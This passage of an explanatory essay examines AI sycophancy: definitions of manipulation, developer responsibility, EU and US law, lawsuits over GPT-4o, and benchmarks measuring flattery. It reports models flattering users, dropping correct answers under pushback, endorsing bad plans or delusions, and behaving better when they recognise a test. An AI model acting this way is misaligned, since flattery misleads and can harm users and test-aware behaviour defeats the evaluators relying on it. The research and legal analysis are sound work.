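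*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four features that a definition of manipulation by AI might include. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour raises its reward, or lowers its error, during training. It has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves some objective. Its influence is covert to the degree that people are unaware of how it is trying to change them. The last feature is harm, which one can measure by asking whether people would have been better off without the influence.

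The April version of GPT-4o probably had an incentive to flatter, because one of its reward signals came from users' approval. Intent is much more doubtful. One test for intent is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts its behaviour to keep its influence, but OpenAI's accounts of the update don't report such a test. Sycophancy isn't always covert. The reply about the novelty business was blatant, but half of the students in the debugging experiment noticed no difference between a more and a less sycophantic chatbot. How much harm flattery does depends on what it is compared with. It looks worse beside a frank reply than beside a neutral one, and someone who would otherwise have asked an equally flattering friend may have lost nothing.

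Carroll and colleagues don't settle on a definition of manipulation, because each feature they consider causes problems. An incentive doesn't guarantee that a system will act on it, and an untrained network could in principle behave manipulatively by luck. A definition without intent would cover a harmful trick that a system tries once while exploring random actions in training, which seems accidental. But researchers haven't agreed on how to measure intent. Judgements of harm are often politically contentious. Carroll and colleagues do think that manipulation probably has to be covert. They also stress that attributing intent to a system doesn't relieve its designers of responsibility.

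Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, propose a definition of manipulation that doesn't require intent. A system manipulates people if they respond in a way that benefits it, and do so because it has bypassed their deliberation, given them a faulty belief or emotion, or put them under pressure. The system benefits if it scores better on its own objective. They require this benefit in order to separate behaviour that training encourages from mere error. They list praise and superficial sympathy among the tactics that might count as manipulation.

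The clause has an odd result for a model's flattery. A model rewarded in training for a thumbs-up benefits when the user clicks it, but not when the user invests $30,000 in novelty sticks. The click could therefore be a product of manipulation, while the loss of the user's savings would be a side effect. A salesperson, by contrast, flatters the customer to make the sale.

In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) defines manipulation as influence that aims to be effective but whose method isn't explained by an aim to reveal reasons to the other person. A manipulator needn't want to deceive anyone, but must be indifferent to whether the method gives people good reasons. Klenk's example is a website owner whose software tests several designs and automatically adopts the one that sells most. That design may trick customers even though the owner wanted only sales.

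The aim needn't be anyone's conscious purpose either. Klenk allows a system to have goals in the sense that its parts have functions, the way a "watch next video" button serves to keep people watching. In 2024 Klenk treated chatbots tuned for effective influence as a future possibility. A year later, OpenAI took a step in that direction by using thumbs-up clicks as a reward, although approval is a less specific target than a sale.

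To detect indifference, Klenk suggests imagining what a system would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons, and comparing that with its actual output. For the novelty business, the imagined reply would have discussed costs, competitors and whether anyone would buy a second stick, which is far from what the actual reply did. Klenk acknowledges that the test needs a clearer account of what revealing reasons involves, and that the definition of manipulation might cover all generative AI. That risk seems smaller for a model whose training also rewards correctness, because an aim at least close to giving good reasons then partly explains some of its answers.

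### Is a habit that earned approval an accident?

Klenk excludes purely accidental influence from manipulation, and Carroll and colleagues want to separate chance behaviour from systematic behaviour. Unintended sycophancy is systematic rather than a matter of chance, since trained models flatter and give way at rates that researchers can measure and reproduce. But a regular effect can still be accidental in the sense of being a by-product. A heart makes a thumping noise as reliably as it pumps blood, but natural selection favoured hearts for the pumping.

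The same distinction applies to the origins of sycophancy. If users reward flattering answers and training makes those answers more common, the model flatters because users approved of flattery. The flattery isn't an accident in either sense, even if the developer wanted only useful answers and took approval as a sign of usefulness.

Olmo 3's habit of giving way is closer to the thumping noise, because it was a side effect of using a teacher model that the developers had preferred for its quality. Carroll and colleagues could still say that the model had an incentive, because the habit raised its implicit reward, but it is hard to see what goal the habit served. The same is true of a base model's deference to a professor, which the model learned by predicting text.

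Two models might therefore apologize for a correct answer in the same words, and only one of them would be manipulating the user. We judge people in a similar way. Klenk points out that "you promised to give it to me!" can be a guilt trip or a harmless remark, and that we can't tell which from the words. We usually have some idea of a person's motive, but to tell whether a chatbot is manipulating them, users would need to know its training history, which commercial developers mostly keep private.

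### The dispute over dark patterns

The same disagreement arose outside philosophy in April 2025. A day before OpenAI published its first explanation of the faulty update, the blogger Sean Goedecke compared the flattery to a dark pattern in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*. Dark patterns are interfaces that trick people into doing things they would rather not do, such as keeping a subscription that takes one click to start but a phone call to cancel. Goedecke argued that constant praise similarly gets people to spend more time with the chatbot.

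Some readers objected that sycophancy was an emergent behaviour and that dark patterns have to be intentional. Goedecke replied that dark patterns can be accidental, because a customer facing a broken "unsubscribe" button doesn't care whether someone broke it on purpose. The harm to the customer is the same either way, but that doesn't show that the company has done the same wrong. The reply also conflicts with Goedecke's own definition, which covers interfaces "designed to trick users". The website owner in Klenk's example is a better comparison for sycophancy, because the software keeps the misleading design because of the results it produces, whereas a button may simply break.

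Goedecke also replied that sycophancy is largely deliberate, since companies compete for users and for places in rankings where people vote for the answer they prefer. As evidence, Goedecke quotes Mikhail Parakhin, whom the post describes as an AI insider. Parakhin wrote that people had reacted badly to reading descriptions of themselves in a chatbot's memory feature, such as "Has narcissistic tendencies", and gave this as the reason for "the extreme sycophancy RLHF". If Parakhin is right, someone chose to make the chatbot flatter users in order to spare their feelings.

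That is one person's remark, and it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account or with the later reporting. The evidence for a deliberate pursuit of approval and repeat visits is much stronger. "Dark pattern" is a fair name for sycophancy if the term includes designs that companies keep because they work. But Carroll and colleagues note that people generally craft dark patterns by hand, and no one has shown that the sycophancy in the April update was a dark pattern in that narrower sense.

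### What this means for transparency and easy exit

If unchosen flattery isn't a nudge, neither legitimacy condition applies to it directly. A developer that planned less would then have less to disclose, which is a poor incentive. But the conditions would still apply to what the developer did choose, such as a reward signal based on users' approval.

If an influence that no one chose is a nudge, it has no author to defend it, but people can still find out about it. Schmidt adopts Bovens's standard of the watchful person and adds that detecting a nudge should take only reasonable effort. With no intention to detect, that person would have to learn the influence's cause and effect. In the invented example, the most useful fact would be that the adviser praises 80 per cent of bad plans. Schmidt also wants transparency to continue after a nudge is in place, so that people keep control over it.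 A developer who discovers a habit only after release could not have disclosed it earlier.

Easy exit doesn't depend on anyone having chosen the influence either. Parmer thinks that a nudge respects people's ability to guide themselves only if their own reasons can interrupt it. A user might decide that the market for novelty sticks is too small and give that more weight than the chatbot's praise. Or the user might learn that the chatbot praises almost everything and stop treating its praise as a reason. Parmer knew of no experiment that had directly tested whether such reasons interrupt a nudge. The later study of warning labels is discouraging, because the labels didn't reliably reduce a sycophantic chatbot's influence.

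If the flattery is manipulation, the value of disclosing it depends on how manipulation is defined. Carroll and colleagues hold that people who know about an influence and meaningfully agree to it can be persuaded by it but not manipulated, so an honest label could make the flattery acceptable to users who want it. Klenk denies that manipulation has to be hidden. Customers trapped in a subscription that is tedious to cancel often know what the company is doing. Klenk also warns that defining manipulation as hidden makes it partly the victims' job to uncover it. On this view, a label wouldn't be enough, and the developer would have to stop rewarding the model for approval it can win without giving good reasons.

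## When knowing about an influence makes keeping it a choice

A developer may honestly say that it never meant its chatbot to flatter people, but that excuse is weaker once the developer knows about the flattery and leaves it in place. Ivanković and Moles offer an argument for this, although they were defending deliberate nudging and weren't writing about chatbots.

Hausman and Welch objected that a deliberately arranged setting, unlike an accidental one, imposes someone's will on others. Ivanković and Moles think this distinction loses most of its moral importance when the person in charge can reliably predict the effects of each available setting.

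### Three cafeteria managers

In their version, Carolyn runs a single cafeteria. She can predict what customers will choose under every layout she could use, including a random one and the current one. A customer who has read about such layouts in a magazine accuses her of manipulating him. Carolyn replies that she has to choose some layout and has a good idea where each one will steer people. Since she can't avoid steering her customers, doing so isn't wrong in itself, though they may still object to the direction.

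Naïve Bill has spent a week at Heuristics School and knows what one layout does. If he tries that layout on his customers, they can fairly complain, because he could have picked one whose effects he didn't know.

The angry customer then organises a protest, and Carolyn loses her job. The few remaining staff know nothing about behaviour, but happen to set out the food almost exactly as she did. James, who is as expert as Carolyn, takes over, recognises the layout's effects and leaves it unchanged. Ivanković and Moles conclude that customers have as much or as little reason to complain about James as about Carolyn. James didn't arrange the food, but he is responsible for the effects because he could predict and prevent them. On this evidence-based view, it hardly matters whether someone who can reliably predict a setting's effects created the setting or let it stand.

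A developer who discovers an unintended habit in a model is in much the same position as James. The influence arose by accident, and someone who understood it decided to keep it.

Everyone who ran the cafeteria controlled the setting, since they could all move the trays. To control the effects, they also had to know what moving the trays would do. The rest of the staff didn't know this, and Bill controlled the effects only when he used the one layout he understood.

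Ivanković and Moles set the required level of knowledge fairly low. Carolyn needs only a "fairly good idea", which means a good record of predicting which option a layout will promote most and which it will hold back most. She can make occasional mistakes and needn't quantify her predictions. The predictions are about groups, not individuals. A casino can arrange its floor so that most gamblers leave with less money, without knowing whether a particular gambler will pull the lever again. The threshold is easier to reach when there are few options. A prison warden who has only red and green paint, and good evidence of how each affects aggression, can meet it without being an expert on behaviour.

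### Before and after a developer measures the habit

A developer controls the setting from the start, because it decides how to train the model, what goes into the system prompt and when to release the model. But it may have no control over the effects of a disposition until someone measures that disposition. On the evidence-based view, when the Olmo team chose its two Qwen teachers, it was in the same position as the cafeteria's remaining staff.

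Developers need to measure both how often a model flatters people and how the flattery affects them. A sycophancy score measures only the first. Evidence about the effects on people came largely from outside researchers, and Cheng and colleagues' first results appeared in 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn its April update. Developers who have read the later experiments have a fairly good idea that approval makes people surer of themselves, but they have much less basis for predicting what those people will then do. The threshold at which keeping an influence counts as a choice is therefore easier to meet for users' confidence than for their conduct.

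Developers can't excuse a habit by saying they don't know which users it will affect. If Anthropic's figure of 25 per cent for sycophancy in relationship guidance is accurate, the company can expect about 250 sycophantic conversations in every thousand, even though it can't predict which ones.

Deciding what counts as a company's knowledge is harder. Ivanković and Moles say in a footnote that a senior official without expertise can be in Carolyn's position if she can draw on experts' knowledge and give them orders. This bears on the testers' warning before the April launch, because an executive who never read the Slack channel might still have been able to draw on its contents. But the standard would be very demanding if it covered everything any employee had ever written down.

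A developer that has measured its model's flattery but can't predict the effects of any other version resembles Bill, who knows what one layout does and uses it. The comparison is imperfect, because Bill could easily have arranged the food differently, whereas the developer might have to withdraw a useful product. Even so, the developer can't defend itself as Carolyn can, by saying that every available option had known effects.

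The case for responsibility is clearest when a workable alternative exists. In August 2025 OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers even though it had scores showing that the model was far more sycophantic than its replacement. Like James, it kept an influence that it understood and could have ended. That doesn't show that the decision was wrong. Ivanković and Moles stress that their argument doesn't favor any direction. It removes only one reason for keeping a setting, that nobody designed it. Users' wish for a warm chatbot is still a reason, and so are any faults in the alternative, such as needlessly discouraging replies.

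### Intending and foreseeing

Many philosophers think that intending harm is worse than foreseeing it. On this view, a doctor who wants a patient to feel sick acts worse than one who prescribes a drug knowing that it causes nausea. Ivanković and Moles argue that the difference shrinks when the side effect is reasonably certain, though they don't try to settle the wider debate. They imagine a manager who displays iron-enriched food prominently. This benefits most customers but endangers those with haemochromatosis, a rare condition in which iron builds up and damages the organs. A manager who knows this can't dismiss the harm as unintended.

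Ivanković and Moles support the claim with experiments by Joshua Knobe, in which people often judged a foreseen harm as if it were intended. This support is modest, because how people describe an action doesn't settle how wrong it is. The participants also usually didn't treat foreseen benefits as intended, so their answers may partly reflect disapproval of the outcome. Ivanković and Moles also quote the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, who writes that once we understand how a setting affects choice, "intentionality is forced, in a sense". Someone who has to pick a setting and knows what each one will do is close to intending the result.

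Intention may matter more for chatbots than for cafeterias. Ivanković and Moles accept that intention could matter when someone uses a harm as a means to a good result, and point out that none of their own cases is like this. A sycophantic chatbot might be. The flattery is a side effect if a company keeps a flattering model because it is good at mathematics, as OpenAI said it did with GG, but it is a means if the company keeps the model because flattered users return more often.

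### Leaving it to chance

The philosopher T. M. Wilkinson suggests that a random layout would leave nobody under anyone else's control. Ivanković and Moles reply that randomising is often hard to imagine, as with a park or the way a doctor describes a treatment. A true lottery would also have to include layouts the manager knows are dangerous. If the manager removes those first, they have already done some designing, and it is unclear why they should keep useless layouts in.

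Companies can easily randomise a chatbot's behaviour, since they already assign users to different versions at random in A/B tests. But randomising doesn't make the overall effect less predictable. Suppose one version flatters people in 25 per cent of conversations and another in 5 per cent. If the company tosses a coin to choose the version for each conversation, about 15 per cent of conversations will include flattery. The company still decides roughly how many people are flattered, even though it no longer decides which ones.

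### The incentive not to look

Another way to avoid the problem is to remove the person who can make the predictions. On this view, the school was right to sack Carolyn and wrong to hire James. Ivanković and Moles reply that knowledge of behaviour is spreading and that a ban on using it would be hard to monitor. They think that if people with some of this knowledge will get such jobs anyway, it is better to have Carolyns than Bills.

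That reply is about whom to hire, not whether a company should run a test. Knowledge protects Carolyn from the complaint that she steers people at all, but it mostly obliges the developer of a flattering model to act. A company that treated the evidence-based view as a complete account of responsibility would have a reason to cancel its sycophancy tests.

The view therefore needs a separate duty to investigate. Ivanković and Moles don't develop one, but two works they cite come close. Hansen and Jespersen hold that people who find themselves in the role of choice architect, and know that settings influence behaviour everywhere, must arrange choices responsibly. Someone who knows that layouts affect people, but not yet what a particular layout does, therefore has a reason to find out. Evan Selinger and Kyle Powys Whyte argue from trust. They think choice architects need to be competent enough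 for others to rely on them, which includes understanding the science and how people think in particular situations.

Developers have a strong reason to look for sycophancy, because researchers have warned of it for years. They can detect a habit of giving in to users by testing the finished model, whatever caused the habit, so their duty to look doesn't depend on knowing the cause in advance.

Both arguments leave open how much testing is enough and what kind is needed. Blumenthal-Barby proposes that choice architects rely on data about people's satisfaction and happiness with different outcomes. With a chatbot this could make matters worse, since OpenAI decided to release the April update on the evidence of users' satisfaction.

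Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), by three former officials of US consumer protection agencies, describes more concretely what an investigation would cover. The former officials would ask a company what it knew about sycophancy before release and which tests it had learned this from. They would also ask whether it had checked its training data for rewards for agreement and compared how sycophantic and non-sycophantic behaviour affected growth, and a company that had never looked into these things would have to say so.

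### Effect and purpose in the EU AI Act

Legislators also have to choose whether to judge a company by its aims or by what it could foresee. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the "objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

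The word "effect" suggests that the ban can apply even if nobody intended the distortion, but "purposefully" suggests that intent is required. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the original proposal covered only subliminal techniques and only systems meant to change behaviour. Legislators later added manipulative and deceptive techniques, and extended the ban to systems that merely have that effect. However, the word "purposefully" brought back some of the doubt about whether the ban requires intent.

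Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, proposed looking for a purpose in the system itself. Under the test they adopt, a system aims at an outcome if it could have acted otherwise, can recognise the outcome, predicts that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. A flattering chatbot could have given another answer, and approval may have benefited it in training. But nobody has shown that it predicts approval when it praises a business plan, so much sycophancy might not be purposeful under this test.

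The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* interpret purposefully manipulative techniques as those that are designed to undermine people's free choice or that "objectively aim" to do so. The aim may belong to the system, and the ban covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". One example is a system that learns manipulative techniques because they exploit weaknesses in RLHF. This is close to the usual explanation of sycophancy, that models learn to flatter because users approve of it.

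Manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" is exempt, but only if the provider has taken appropriate preventive and mitigating measures where significant harm is reasonably likely. The European Commission doesn't define "incidental". A model that flatters because flattery earned approval would not easily qualify. Olmo 3's habit of giving way is more likely to qualify, since it was a by-product of choosing a more capable teacher. Both cases would depend partly on what the provider could reasonably foresee and what it did about it.

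The guidelines illustrate this with a chatbot meant to encourage a healthy lifestyle. If it pushes some users into extreme exercise without rest or water, and the provider has not taken suitable precautions, the ban applies even though the provider did not intend this. But the provider isn't responsible for harm from outside events in a user's life that it could not foresee or control.

Knowledge matters even more directly in a neighbouring ban, on exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation. The European Commission says a system with an accidental bias against poor people doesn't automatically exploit them. But a provider does exploit them if it knows the system unlawfully discriminates and is likely to cause them significant harm, and fails to correct it. This closely resembles the argument about James, since learning of an accident and leaving it in place changes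 what the provider has done.

The Act also reduces one incentive for developers not to look for manipulative behaviour. It doesn't apply to research and testing before a product goes on the market, so a developer that finds such behaviour in its own laboratory hasn't broken the ban. The developer would risk breaking it by releasing the system without safeguards.

Most flattery would still fall outside the ban, because few compliments cause significant harm. Losing $30,000 on a novelty business might count as significant harm, but a lawyer would have to show that the praise seriously impaired the user's judgement and plausibly caused the investment. The guidelines also recommend reading all the bans narrowly because the fines are so high. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the guidelines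 aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over interpretation.

Amendments to the Act in July 2026 left the wording on manipulation unchanged. They added bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent, which apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The new text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is clearer about unintended behaviour. A provider breaks these bans if it intends the system to produce such material, or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

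The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds that safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the outcome or make it sufficiently unlikely. For now, this rule applies only to the new bans, but a similar one would suit sycophancy well, since researchers can reproduce sycophancy and developers have had years to foresee it.

### Defective designs and missing warnings

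In the United States, people who say that a chatbot harmed them have relied heavily on product liability, the law that lets people injured by a defective product sue its maker. Its rules come mostly from state courts. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* summarises them in a form that many judges follow. A product has a design defect if the maker could have reduced its foreseeable risks by adopting a reasonable alternative design, and the failure to do so left the product not reasonably safe. It has a warning defect if the maker didn't provide reasonable instructions or warnings that would have reduced those risks.

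Neither rule requires a bad intention. Makers also aren't excused for avoiding finding out about a danger, because the *Restatement* treats sellers as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed. In *Borel v. Fibreboard*, a 1973 asbestos case, a US appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said they had a duty to test their products. The duty to investigate is thus well established in this area of law, while writing on nudges only sketches it. Its basis is similar to Selinger and Whyte's, since customers rely on expertise they don't have.

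California, where many of the suits against OpenAI are pending, has stricter rules on design. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), juries there have been able to find a design defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Jurors may use hindsight, so a habit that the developer had not discovered could still count as a defect. But a developer is liable for failing to warn of a risk only if the risk was known, or could have been known from the best scientific knowledge available at the time.

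Applied to sycophancy, these rules raise the same issues as the evidence-based view. A plaintiff could cite published research to show that the risk was knowable, and a less sycophantic model to show that an alternative design was feasible. A plaintiff could also claim that OpenAI should have warned users about the flattery, which is separate from any law that requires a label.

It is uncertain whether a chatbot's words are part of a product's design. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the companion-chatbot company Character Technologies to proceed, but only where they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it. Sycophancy is hard to classify as one or the other, because it is a measurable property of the model that users encounter only in the chatbot's sentences.

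Plaintiffs must also prove causation. Experiments show that flattery shifts average attitudes a little, and chat logs show sycophancy in conversations that ended badly. Neither is enough to prove that a particular person would have been safe with a less sycophantic model.

### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They brought claims for design defect and failure to warn, each under both negligence and strict liability, which doesn't require carelessness. Seven more suits, filed in California that November, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative.

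If the plaintiffs can prove those warnings were given, they won't have to rely only on what OpenAI should have known. But the allegation concerns the original release of GPT-4o in May 2024, so the testers' doubts about the April 2025 update can't prove it. Those doubts would be relevant to harm that occurred during or after that update.

Later cases describe similar behaviour. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a man with bipolar disorder who says that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents many of the plaintiffs, announced three new suits accusing OpenAI of negligence, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Not every suit is mainly about sycophancy, but encouraging a delusion and praising a bad business plan may both come from a tendency to approve of the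 user's ideas.

California's courts are handling many of these cases jointly (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33 (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), which reported on the families' appearance in court, described whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible as still an open question.

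OpenAI's defence in a different case depends partly on what it could have known. A woman sued the company in Florida over a shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. OpenAI answered that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This defence concerns one person's plans, and it would be less persuasive against a claim that the model encourages a predictable share of vulnerable users, just as Carolyn can't excuse a harmful layout by saying that she didn't know who would come to lunch.

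### What the attorneys general want

State attorneys general, who enforce consumer protection law, have asked for changes as well as damages and penalties. In December 2025 a bipartisan group of them wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked the companies to test models for these outputs before release, and to let independent experts examine the models and publish the results without needing permission. They also asked them to publish timelines for detecting and responding to these outputs, and to notify users who had been exposed to harmful ones.

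The letter had no legal force, but it made two of this debate's abstract demands specific. The request for tests before release amounts to a duty to investigate. The response timelines apply to a company in James's position, which has discovered a habit and must decide how long to leave it in place. In June 2026, 42 attorneys general went further and demanded OpenAI's records.

Some states have since gone to court. Florida sued in June, and its attorney general accused OpenAI and Sam Altman of having "ignored internal and external safety warnings" (quoted in Kampmark, *Defective Products*, 2026). Eight more states filed coordinated suits on 14 October. California followed in November with a suit over allegedly deceptive safety claims that called the company a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

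The main charge in the eight suits is that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't. This lets the states avoid some difficulties of product liability, because a company can mislead customers about a habit it never intended. But Bernard and Hendrix report that the states also present sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was working to manipulate users, increase engagement and make people dependent. This claim about purpose is much harder to support, because the public evidence points to an unintended habit. OpenAI's records could show whether anyone saw the flattery as a way to bring users back, and who had read the testers' warning before the April launch.

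## What the developer can measure and what the model can report

What anyone can prove from OpenAI's records will depend partly on what the company had measured. A developer usually tests whether a new model flatters people by running a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the replies. Good benchmarks could give a developer the record of successful prediction that the evidence-based view requires. But each benchmark covers a particular kind of sycophancy, and small details of the set-up can change the result.

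### Tests for opinions, facts, advice and tone

In 2022 Perez and colleagues introduced a test of whether a model repeats the user's opinions. Each prompt contains a short biography that makes the user's views clear, for example that of a 38-year-old doctoral student in computer science at MIT, followed by a question about politics, philosophy or language research with two possible answers. The score is the share of replies that choose the user's side. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that larger models did this more often. According to *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), some models sided with the user in more than 90 per cent of cases.

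In a real discussion a chatbot might set out both sides, but this format makes it pick one, and Yang and colleagues discarded replies that took no clear position when they ran the test. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) adds that when prompts include biographies, researchers may mistake personalisation, which users often want, for sycophancy.

SycEval, which Fanous and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether a model abandons its answer when the user objects. Yang and colleagues used a version of it as their rebuttal benchmark. The model answers a question in mathematics or medicine, a second model grades the answer, and the user objects with one of four rebuttals of increasing strength. The second model then grades the new reply, and any switch between right and wrong counts as sycophancy. Models switched in 58.2 per cent of cases, but that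 figure includes cases where the objection led the model to correct a mistake.

The result also depends on the grader. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 400 questions and a newer model. GPT-4o marked 93 replies to the strongest objection as sycophantic, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, grading the same set of replies, marked only 40. The team's own automated judge rated 20 of those 40 as not sycophantic, so the researchers read those 20. In nine, the model had rightly corrected itself, and in the other eleven it had kept its correct answer and the grader had misread the wording.

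The wording of the objection also affects how often models give way. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) found that naming an alternative answer in the objection made models follow the user 14 to 50 percentage points more often. SycEval had seemed to show that models give way more often when the objection comes before their answer than when it comes after, but in its two mildest versions of the objection, only the early one named an alternative. When Gupta, Jindal and colleagues wrote late objections that named one too, the late objection was more effective in three of five comparisons. They also moved an instruction about the format of the reply from the objection to the original question, with slightly different wording. One small model then gave way 19 points more often and another 8 points less often.

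Personal questions rarely have a correct answer to compare a model's answer with. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead introduces ELEPHANT, a benchmark that measures how often a model protects the user's face, the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of the positive image of themselves that people try to maintain in company. Eight models answered 3,027 personal questions that people had also answered, and GPT-4o checked every answer for four behaviours.

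| Share of answers to personal questions (%) | Models, on average | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings | 76 | 22 |
| Uses indirect language | 87 | 20 |
| Suggests only ways of coping or thinking | 53 | 17 |
| Accepts the user's framing | 90 | 60 |

A fifth measure uses Reddit posts about quarrels. On average, the models cleared 42 per cent of the writers whom the community had blamed, with a range from 18 to 65 per cent. A later version of the benchmark, which Yang and colleagues used, also retells some quarrels from the other person's side. Clearing both narrators is better evidence of bias than a high rate of clearing, because a model that does so is probably siding with whoever is speaking.

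ELEPHANT counts sympathy towards a model's sycophancy score whether or not the advice is sound. Pulipaka and colleagues showed this with 50 pairs of replies written by a model. Both replies in a pair had the same sympathetic opening, but one reached a sound conclusion and the other simply flattered the user. The validation measure flagged all 50 sound replies and 48 of the 50 flattering ones. The framing measure did better on these pairs, but in a second test it flagged at least 70 per cent of sound replies in every style. When the team told a model to avoid sympathy, its validation score fell to 2.5 per cent, but more than half of its replies failed the team's own test of whether they responded properly to what the person had shared. A developer who trained a model to lower its ELEPHANT score might therefore make it colder without making it more honest.

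Batzner and colleagues found that none of the methods they reviewed measured whether people perceive a model as sycophantic. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*. They wrote 30 statements about a chatbot's behaviour, asked people to read a conversation and rate their agreement with each one, and kept the eight that worked best. Three of the eight concern uncritical agreement, such as whether the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint, three concern obsequiousness, such as excessive flattery, and two concern excitement.

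Three studies involved 877 people. Participants in the second rated chatbots that researchers had told to flatter and agree 4.09 out of 5 on average, and chatbots told to challenge the user 2.70. People trusted a chatbot less if they found it obsequious, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.34 in two studies. Uncritical agreement had almost no correlation with trust. This fits the debugging experiment, in which students trusted the more sycophantic chatbot about as much as the other.

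The participants read other people's conversations, and people may notice less when the praise is for their own plan. Language models can also apply the scale, which makes it inexpensive to use, and the three tested separated the two kinds of chatbot even more sharply than people did. But the researchers had pushed the chatbots towards opposite extremes, so it is unclear whether automated raters would detect a mild habit.

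### Why the scores disagree

A model can seem stubborn on one of these tests and sycophantic on another. After DPO, for example, Tülu 3 seldom changed its answer to an easy question when the user objected without giving a reason, but it nearly always agreed with the user on matters of opinion.

Training can also move two scores in opposite directions. Yang and colleagues found that SmolLM3 abandoned 66 per cent of its correct answers as a base model and 43 per cent in its final version, while its agreement with users' opinions rose from 71 to 92 per cent. Similarly, Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least sycophantic model on ELEPHANT and the most sycophantic on SycEval.

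These results needn't conflict. A model that is highly confident in a calculation can resist strong pressure from the user, but a political question may have no answer it can be confident in. A model can also criticise a user's behaviour bluntly and still have low confidence in its own arithmetic. A developer who wants one overall score has to decide how much each kind of sycophancy matters, which no benchmark can determine.

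A more basic limit is that somebody has to notice and name a behaviour before anyone can write a test for it. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, argue that tests built around agreement and changed answers overlook praise, selective framing and omission. They propose asking whether a knowledgeable, honest and objective adviser would have said something materially different. That question helps someone who already suspects a reply, but it doesn't tell a developer which replies to examine. In April 2025 OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, which researchers had named years earlier, and a developer is much less likely to have a test for a habit that has no name.

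### What recent models score

Companies publish sycophancy scores, but each uses its own test. OpenAI's figure for GPT-5 was an automated grader's score on a set of prompts, while Anthropic's was the share of real conversations in which the model was sycophantic. Nobody can tell from these figures which company's model flatters more.

Pulipaka and colleagues compared eight recent models on the same 390 scenarios. In each, a language model plays a user who sends five messages and adapts to the replies. One user, anxious about a performance review, presses for help justifying manipulated test data. An automated judge scores each conversation by its worst reply. The failure rates included 26.2 per cent for Grok 4.6, 27.4 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, 42.3 per cent for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 55.1 per cent for GLM 5.3 and 64.4 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. About a third of the failures were severe.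 In 94 per cent of them the fault came after the model's first reply, so a test with a single exchange would have missed most of them.

The team also tried a system prompt instructing the models to put accuracy first. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate fell to 3.1 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash's to 7.4 per cent. But in a separate set of 110 conversations testing whether the model responded properly to what users had shared, Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5 to 41.8 per cent. Another prompt, instructing the models to be both accurate and warm, reduced Gemini's sycophancy rate to 24.9 per cent without making the model colder.

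The researchers had tuned this last prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. But a developer who can remove more than half of a model's sycophancy by changing its instructions will find it hard to argue that no workable alternative existed.

None of these percentages is an estimate of how often ordinary users encounter sycophancy. The team wrote two versions of every scenario and kept the one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed if it failed only one. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* suggests that a test run through one access mode may not describe what people get through another. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would with real users. A developer can avoid that problem by scoring real conversations, as Anthropic did, but only for habits it has already thought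 to look for.

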